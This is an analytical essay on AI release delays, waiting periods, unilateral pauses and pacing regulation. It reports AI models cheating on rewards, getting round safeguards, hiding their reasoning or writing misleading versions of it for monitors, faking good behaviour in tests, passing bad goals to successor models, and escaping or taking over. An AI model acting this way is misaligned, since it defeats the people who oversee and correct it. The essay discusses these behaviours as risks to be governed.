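The economist Charles Jones puts economic growth on the scale as well. In the first model of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises incomes by 10% for every year that people use it but brings a fixed chance of human extinction each year. Society should keep using it as long as

g / d > v

Here g is the yearly growth from AI, d is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. People in the United States consume about $40,000 a year, and their choices suggest they value a year of life at around $250,000, so v is about 6.

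With a 1% yearly risk, g / d is 10, so society should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With a 2% risk, g / d is 5, which is already below v, so society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to show how much the answer depends on the risk.

People value their lives more highly as they get richer, so v rises with income. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If the benefit shrinks slowly, society should run AI for 40 years at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. If it shrinks faster, at a rate economists often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

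In a second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and takes the whole risk at that moment. AI then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that Jones's planner would accept.

| How quickly extra money loses its value (risk aversion) | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
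|---|---|---|
| Slowly (about 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, economic growth alone justifies very little risk. Even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only to about 7% and 3%, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer lives justify more risk because they directly offset the risk of death. The case against delay therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth.

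Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all future generations would live longer. But that second result assumes that a world without AI never gets those medical gains. If AI is only delayed, the gains come later and far less is lost.

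Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, and says that including it might make a delay the best choice. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model adds this possibility, and a 2025 correction to its code showed that some pause is best in certain cases. For both Bostrom and Jones, the decision therefore depends on how much safer a given delay would make AI, which is unknown.

### What did the restrictions prevent?

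The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence on whether the biology restrictions of 2025 prevented anything. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though they worked only with a harmless stand-in. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

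Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and those who succeeded needed fewer attempts. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

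The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That suggests modest help and probably rules out a very large effect, at least for these people and these models.

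The trial is much weaker evidence about the models that developers restricted in 2026. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and its assessments found that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic also worries about states and other skilled groups, who already have the laboratory experience that the novices lacked. The novices struggled partly because they had trouble handling the equipment, which Anthropic is now working to let Claude operate directly. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

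Some evidence suggests that safeguards can prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It had been running the models without those safeguards during internal testing. This is a developer's judgment about its own product, but it concerns a real attack.

We learn very little about rare catastrophes from a year without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biology safeguards halve the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. They would save 500 lives a year on average, though in almost every year nobody would notice a difference. If the same safeguards delay by three weeks a drug that will save 10,000 people a year, about 580 people die who would have been saved. These two figures are close, and the estimate of the attack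 risk could easily be ten times too high or too low.

A developer can improve this trade-off without settling that estimate. If it verifies the drug's researchers and gives them the full model, it can avoid most of the 580 deaths while keeping the safeguards for everyone else. Anthropic has begun to do this through its life sciences programme, but every month a qualified laboratory waits for admission adds to the harm from the delay.

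## Does delaying release help if the developer keeps using the model?

Much of the harm from delaying a release falls on patients, biologists and network defenders, while the developer can keep using the model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, the first model of that class on general sale. Such a delay makes misuse harder because criminals can't access the model. It helps much less if the danger is the model's own behaviour, because the developer is already running the model in its data centres and may be using it to help build the next one.

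### From one model to the next

An essay of July 2026 from the AI Futures Project's secondary blog, *Beware delaying public deployment*, develops this objection. Its author worries about an AI system seizing power, either for goals of its own or on behalf of one person or a small group. The essay describes a simplified cycle:

1. A developer deploys a model internally, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
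2. The developer releases the successor to the public. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the developer puts it to work on the next model, and the cycle starts again.

The author thinks that testing each model before release, and releasing only the safe ones, would come too late to prevent the catastrophe in this story, which follows a public release. The final model's goals depend on the models that did the research behind it, and any of those models with bad goals could have passed them on. By then the test would probably fail too, because a model capable of taking over might fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful model, and the model might escape or someone might steal it.

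The least certain step in the argument is that one model's goals shape the next model's. According to Amodei, models can't yet build a successor without people, who have some chance of noticing interference. That chance shrinks as models do more of the research and people check less of it.

The author also worries that delaying release harms people outside the company. If the public has only older models, voters and governments don't see how fast AI is improving, and outside safety researchers have to study weaker systems. Meanwhile, the company has abilities nobody else has, which concentrates power. The author thinks that sharing a model with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a full release, and recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment.

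Some existing laws have the same weakness as a delayed release. California's SB 53, for instance, makes large developers publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model to the public. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law to require an assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. That would bring the check forward to the point where the essay's author thinks it matters most.

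### Will the gap grow?

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart in METR's November assessment to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models scored on average about 5 points higher on a capability index. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the estimate leaves out any earlier use by smaller teams.

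In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. One reason is that the same delay leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. If the public is three months behind and capability doubles every six months, the internal model is 1.4 times as capable as the public one. If capability doubles every three months, it is twice as capable. Patel also thinks the delay will get longer. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers and interfaces, deal with lawyers, and train the model for jobs such as designing slides, none of which helps AI research. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more people's work.

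Patel adds that companies will need customers less. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes his figures, which come from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. But everyone else still accounts for about two-thirds, and a company that has just sold shares to the public can't easily tell its investors that it has stopped selling its best product. Patel's forecast is more convincing for a company that believes it is close to superintelligence than for one that still needs revenue to buy next year's chips.

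### Reasons to delay a release anyway

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes its case tentatively and concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It says the effect is less clear over one to five years, because people learn about a model's risks by using it, and a public release gives more defenders access to it. It argues that delays probably make misuse worse in the longer term, because society will be less prepared for whatever more advanced AI can do.

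A developer could instead deliberately keep the gap wide, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. The author takes this strategy seriously but considers it fragile and expensive. If someone suddenly released or leaked a much stronger model, the public would face the whole jump in capability at once.

The author made these judgments when Mythos was the most worrying model, and thought models at its level carried little risk of catastrophic misuse. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has broken into a hardened network that its predecessor had failed to breach. Delaying release therefore probably has a larger near-term benefit now than it did in July, at least for cyber abilities.

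The author also concedes that a public model speeds up AI research elsewhere, which is plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Other developers can use the model in their own research or distil it, which shortens the time before very advanced AI and reduces the leading developer's advantage. A developer could limit this by blocking help with frontier AI development, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. That restriction looks more reasonable if it allows an early release than it does on its own, since the public can use the model for nearly everything else.

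Finally, delaying a release may be a first step towards slowing development. Events since July fit this idea. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, and by November it had also delayed some training and internal use. But the summer's break-ins explain that change at least as well. The author asks people who support delays as a step towards slowing development to say so openly.

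### Models that may never come out

By November, some people inside the companies were considering making the delay permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

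They were particularly worried about two problems. In reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting round safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

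Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models. But the account is consistent with what the companies have disclosed about the summer's break-ins, some of which involved unreleased models. The people Mills spoke to disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the companies, which could still sell products based on them for science, mathematics or business.

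An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply is right, partly because outsiders may obtain an internal model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from the spring of 2026, puts the security of leading AI companies at about level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not states. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Companies also keep versions of models without safeguards, and train others to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A thief might therefore get something more dangerous than any product the company would have released.

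Patel goes further and argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous for AI research. He compares keeping it for research to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because the dog can't be trusted in the park. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, he writes, they can't be trusted to catch agents that tamper with the next model's training data.

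This holds for a model that the company can't control, but not for every model that is unsafe to release. Suppose a model does whatever its user asks, and one jailbreak attempt in 10,000 gets it to help with a virus. With millions of users, some would soon succeed. A few thousand employees, whom the company has vetted and can watch, probably wouldn't try. The company would have a good reason to use the model internally while it improved the classifiers. This wouldn't apply if the model hid its reasoning or broke out of test environments, because the company's own staff would be the first people exposed to the danger.

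### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts the developer's own research. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, models write code that filters training data, as they have for years. At the other end, "full RSI", each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He thinks full RSI would be dangerous for any company to do, and wants a law that sets a limit somewhere short of that.

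His proposal, which Lifland quotes in full, is that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. The Straits Times presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

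Anthropic's rule applies for the first 14 days after it has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and covers only research meant to improve future models' capabilities. Staff can still use the model to test its safety, write code for products or repair security flaws. So the rule slows one especially worrying use, but a model that would attack the company's systems if given the chance could get that chance while doing other work.

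annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had worked through the design of such a rule a few weeks earlier. The starting point matters a great deal. Developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters at different stages of training, and an unfinished model may already be good at research. If the clock starts only when training ends, staff could use a late checkpoint for research beforehand without breaking the letter of the rule.

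annawang would instead cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the checkpoint and could then use it only for safety testing until the period ended. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule and easier to check, because nobody has to decide whether a piece of research was meant to improve capabilities. Plenty of work serves both purposes, such as fixing a slow training pipeline.

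Two weeks is long enough to run existing tests. OpenAI needed only several days of evaluations to conclude that it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. But two weeks is far too short to build a new test, and in the sentence committing Anthropic to the wait, Amodei doesn't make ending it depend on any result.

### How much time would a wait gain?

Häggström supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would then gain humanity 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He calls his assumptions optimistic, since six generations may be far too many and he assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

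The second assumption makes a big difference, because staff can continue their research with the previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days sets the developer back by

W × (1 − 1/s)

days. If the new model makes research 25% faster, each 14-day wait loses about 3 days, or 17 over six generations. If it doubles the speed, the loss is 7 days each time and 42 in all. Häggström's 84 days would require the old model and the staff to achieve nothing in the meantime.

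Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which allows for this continuing research. Lifland also used the project's modelling, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other.

| Estimate | 14-day wait | 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Häggström's method, six generations | 84 days | 360 to 540 days |
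| Gould and Bostock, delay to superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Lifland, delay to full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Lifland, delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |

Häggström's method gives about 12 to 18 months for the longer wait, but only because it leaves out the research that would continue. The other estimates are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. Lifland still likes the idea and wants longer periods. His group estimates that even the 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay dangerous capabilities by more than the six-week postponement of pretraining does.

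A wait also limits how quickly models can help build their successors, which matters more if progress becomes extremely fast. If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 successive models a year, a 60-day wait allows 6, and a 90-day wait allows 4. Anthropic released new versions of Fable every ten to twelve weeks between June and November, so a 90-day wait could already slow it down, while a 14-day wait would do little until models arrived several times as often. The best argument for the 14-day wait is probably that it would burden Anthropic little now but limit the process when people had the least time to react.

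### Releasing the model before using it for research

Patel supports waiting periods but would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The public version could have classifiers and refuse to help with frontier AI research, so Anthropic could have used Mythos for research once Fable had been out long enough. Brinton also wants to limit internal research to models that are already public, and *Beware delaying public deployment* favors public release before internal research use for models that can nearly automate AI research.

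This rule would stop a company from using the delay to get further ahead of everyone else. It would also give the company a strong reason to finish its safeguards, because its own research would depend on them. If the model did misbehave, it would probably do so first in ordinary use, where the stakes are lower than in training its successor.

AdamYedidia finds most of this persuasive but doubts that three months of public use without incident would show that a model is safe for AI research. This doubt is justified, because a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet doesn't give the model access to the next model's training data, and a model that can recognise a test may also recognise that difference. Public use is a good way to find jailbreaks and common faults, but the company still has to test for itself what a model does with access to training systems, and monitor it closely during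 the test.

Patel's rule also has a drawback that Amodei's lacks. If a model's misuse safeguards aren't ready, the company has to choose between stopping its research with that model and releasing it too early. Unless a regulator had the power to block a bad release, the rule could increase the misuse that delays are good at preventing.

### Matching the delay to the danger

| What the developer delays | Misuse by outsiders | Loss of control inside the company | Concentration of power |
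|---|---|---|---|
| Public release only | Less, until rivals catch up or someone steals the model | Hardly any effect | More |
| Use in AI research, for a set period | Hardly any direct effect | Slower self-improvement, but other internal risks remain | The leader advances more slowly, but outsiders still lack the model |
| Use in AI research until after public release | Possibly more in the near term | Slower self-improvement, with some evidence from public use | Less |
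| All internal use except safety tests | Hardly any direct effect | Less, though tests can also go wrong | Less while the delay lasts |
| Training of the next model | Postponed | Postponed | Depends on what rivals do |

Some of the restrictions of 2026 suit their dangers better than others. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because outsiders might use it to attack software, so delaying release made sense even while staff kept using the model. OpenAI was right to restrict its own research after the attack on Hugging Face, since no customer had been involved. The proposal to keep frontier models permanently inside the companies is the least suited to its danger, because its supporters fear that nobody can control these models but would let staff keep using them to build stronger ones.

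## Can one developer hold back while others do not?

A developer that delays a model or slows its own research usually has rivals that do neither. If one of them will soon offer the same ability with weaker safeguards, the careful developer gives up its lead for very little added safety. Anthropic relied on this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument's strength depends largely on how far behind the rivals are.

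### How much time does a delay buy?

Suppose a developer could release a model with a dangerous ability today but waits d months, and its nearest rival without comparable safeguards is L months behind. The delay keeps the ability from criminals for at most d or L months, whichever is shorter. Once the rival has caught up, further delay only withholds the model from the developer's own customers.

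The rivals that matter here are mostly makers of open-weight models, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. In its latest estimate, from October, Epoch AI puts these models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap in general capability is smaller, about four months on average, according to Epoch's data in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

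*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and reports a wider spread. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

The table applies the rule to three of these lags, as an illustration.

| Length of the delay | Rival 2 months behind | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 6.5 months behind |
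|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks gained | 6 weeks gained | 6 weeks gained |
| 6 months | 2 months gained | 4 months gained | 6 months gained |
| 12 months | 2 months gained | 4 months gained | 6.5 months gained |

The objection is strong against a year-long delay. If a rival were four months behind, honest customers would go without the model for eight months after criminals had an equivalent. But the objection has almost no force against a six-week delay, and most of the delays in 2026 lasted weeks.

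Some evidence also suggests that developers have not yet waited too long in this sense. Raschka counts each lag from the day a closed model became public, so any delay before release had ended by the time the open-weight model caught up. But a rival can be much closer in a particular skill than a general index indicates.

### What changes the sum?

Rivals can learn from a released model by distilling it, but the simple rule assumes that they advance at the same speed whatever the careful developer does. Suppose a rival needs four months to match the new model if it can study it, and seven months on its own. If the developer releases today, an equivalent model without safeguards appears in month four. If the developer waits six months, the equivalent appears in month seven, so the delay postpones it by three months. Nobody has published a good measure of how much of the real lag depends on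 copying.

The rival that takes a developer's customers may also be a different company from the one that gives criminals dangerous capabilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead that it can use. So Anthropic could well fall behind if it delayed a release by six weeks. But OpenAI's models have safeguards too, and if Astra's hold, its release does not give criminals what Anthropic is holding back. A short delay can therefore hurt a developer commercially and still be useful, a possibility that the competitive objection leaves out.

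The value of a few weeks depends on how people use them. Anthropic rebuilt Fable 5's cyber safeguards in about three weeks, well within even the shortest lag in the table. Defenders with access to the model can repair a good deal of software in two months, but a legislature can do very little in that time.

The competitive objection, like OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals, applies mainly to misuse and is much weaker when the danger is a model's own behaviour.

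### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's pretraining delay. The company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). This counts against the idea that a company's share price falls immediately whenever it acts cautiously.

The market's reaction proves little beyond that. The shares had been trading for only eleven days. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, so Amodei's statement that no security incident had caused the delay may have relieved investors. His essay also contained proposals for legislation and news of staff moves. Investors might have liked any of these, or decided that six weeks was too short to matter, or concluded that the next model must be impressive. Separating these effects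 would require many such announcements and a comparison with similar companies on the same days.

The rise also fits the suspicion that AI companies talk about danger to sell shares. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) had answered that suspicion in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but sincere people can still choose a delay that helps their business.

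### Race to the Top

Amodei answers the competitive objection by arguing that a careful company changes what its rivals do. It shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals then adopt it because recruits, customers or journalists reward it. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

Recruitment is his main example. When someone joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

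The mechanism probably works for some things. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But publishing a framework is a small sacrifice compared with losing months of progress. Google, Meta and xAI have not publicly matched Anthropic's delays, and a recruit who admires restraint may still prefer to work on the best model.

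Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic draws its competitors into one race towards superintelligence and another towards a safety standard that he considers woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

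Some invented numbers show how much the strategy has to achieve. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 5% chance, independently of each other. With both operating, the total risk is 24%. If the careful company closed and nothing else changed, the risk would be 20%. The careful company therefore makes the world safer only if its example has cut the rival's risk by more than four percentage points, from above 24% to 20%. If it also accelerates the rival, its example has to reduce the risk by more than that. Amodei believes Anthropic passes this kind of test, and it may, but nobody has measured how much risk it adds or removes.

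In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he isn't sure whether being able to build such a technology more safely than the competition makes it moral to build it. He is sure that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

### Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness

In November 2026 a dispute broke out over whether careful companies should be in the AI race at all. Alexander had published *Against SURA*, which attacks a position he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of it: companies that take alignment seriously must stop, their employees must quit, and countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever their competitors do. Alexander objects that the position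 has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

Alexander does want a pause. His first choice, Plan A, is a global one. He expects it to fail, though, and wants to preserve a fallback that he calls Plan C. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over the others.
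2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They use the pause to make one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

If the most conscientious people and companies leave now, nobody will be able to carry this out. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C. He disagrees about the effect of leaving, arguing that people who quit and explain why can make a global pause more likely. He also thinks the reasonable versions of SURA probably help Plan C. Companies that push capabilities forward to keep their lead also use up the time everyone needs.

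Resignations get attention, though that attention may not lead to a pause. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety and later spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. According to Soares, when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation.

Buterin objects on moral grounds, citing a principle from Alexander's own earlier writing that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because any group convinced of its own goodness could use the same reasoning to race for dangerous power. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and a cruder wish for American dominance. Stopping passes the test easily, since the race would end if every company stopped. But Alexander worries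 about the case where only the conscientious companies stop.

Alexander's reply consists mostly of analogies, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes it at length. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed. Pace offers other analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the militia or arrest it too.

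These analogies rest on different assumptions about how dangerous a carefully built AI would be. Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine, but a superintelligence might kill everyone even if careful people build it. Pace's comparison fits better if the careful company's AI would be nearly as dangerous as the careless one's, and Alexander's fits better if good engineering can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes.

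Another problem with Plan C is that its pause can last only until the first company outside the agreement catches up, which might take less than a month if Anthropic paused alone. That could be long enough to finish a set of tests, but it would be far too short if Lifland is right that safety needs many years.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It moves staff to alignment and products and keeps paying them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

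This limits what the company can lose. If it stops for two months and nobody follows, it loses about two months. If even one close rival also stops, both can wait longer, because the time they have then depends on the next company behind them.

Irving argues that it would be no easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. His own plan has a similar weakness at the end, when someone must decide that the others will not follow.

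Anthropic's pretraining delay has some of these features. The company chose its own terms, moved staff to safety work and set a date to reconsider. But it continued its smaller-scale research and did not tie the length of the delay to what its rivals do.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The signatories requested the means to slow down without calling for a slowdown.

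They had good reason to address the government, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. It does so because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse goods for customers. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately agreed to sell nothing better than their current models until the summer, a court might well treat them as a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei calls some of the most useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

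The same difficulty affects the shared limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Such an agreement answers the competitive objection, since no developer that keeps to it falls behind another that does. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competition authority could read the same words as a warning, because customers would get weaker products for longer while the leading companies kept their positions. There is therefore a strong case for letting a public body set the terms.

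### Embedded evaluators

Companies also have to know that the others are keeping their word. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

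Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. According to Amodei, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* then advocated similar steps across the industry. If he is right, this is one of the better examples of a practice spreading beyond the company that started it.

Evaluators with this access could settle some questions that outsiders can't. They could check Anthropic's original schedule to see whether the six-week delay postponed anything, or find out whether a company that had promised to stop a training run had quietly started a similar one under another name. But they can't make a company keep a promise, and a company that gives them access voluntarily can withdraw it. That is why Amodei wants a law requiring access at every frontier company.

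### What would a law limit?

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down today with very little preparation. They describe four ways to do it, ordered roughly from simplest to most demanding.

- *A temporary pause.* Companies could, for instance, have to spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
- *Shares of computing power.* A company might have to spend at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for improving its models. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so it would gain little by hiding capability research there.
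- *A limit on the models used for AI research.* Companies could use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- *A limit on risk.* Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum.

Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk ideal if the government can run it well, because it rewards a company for choosing a safer method. Their example limit is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month for each company, which adds up to about 11% over a year. This kind of limit also depends most on judgment, because an assessor would have to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk for an event that has never happened, whereas anyone with access to the records can check how many chips a company used for each purpose.

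The news site Transformer compares three congressional proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If capability doubled every six months, models would by then be eight times as capable.

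The companies have their own views on how far such a law should override state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic draft that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on these points.

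### China

An American law would bind only American companies, so the competitive objection would still apply between countries. Suppose the United States stopped improving its models for two years while Chinese developers, four months behind, continued at their present pace. Under the simple rule, the pause would delay progress at the frontier by four months, and the Chinese models would be 20 months ahead of the American ones when it ended.

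Amodei gives this as a reason for rejecting a full stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He wants it to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the AI incident hotline that the White House agreed with China in September. Export controls fit his plan for pacing because anything that holds China back lets the United States slow down for longer. But they may also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

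Lifland and colleagues reply that the simple rule is too pessimistic, because an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal. A single company's slowdown would affect its rivals in the same way, and the size of the effect is just as uncertain here. China's 64-day lag at Kimi's launch could reflect heavy copying, or Chinese developers who are nearly as good as the Americans and would manage without copying.

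Lifland doesn't rely on that effect. He thinks the American lead is far shorter than the many years that safety requires, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He favours an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's conditional pause on a larger scale, and it too would limit the loss if nobody followed. That is harder for a country, though, because negotiations can drag on and a government may find it awkward to admit that they have failed.

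### Opponents of any limit

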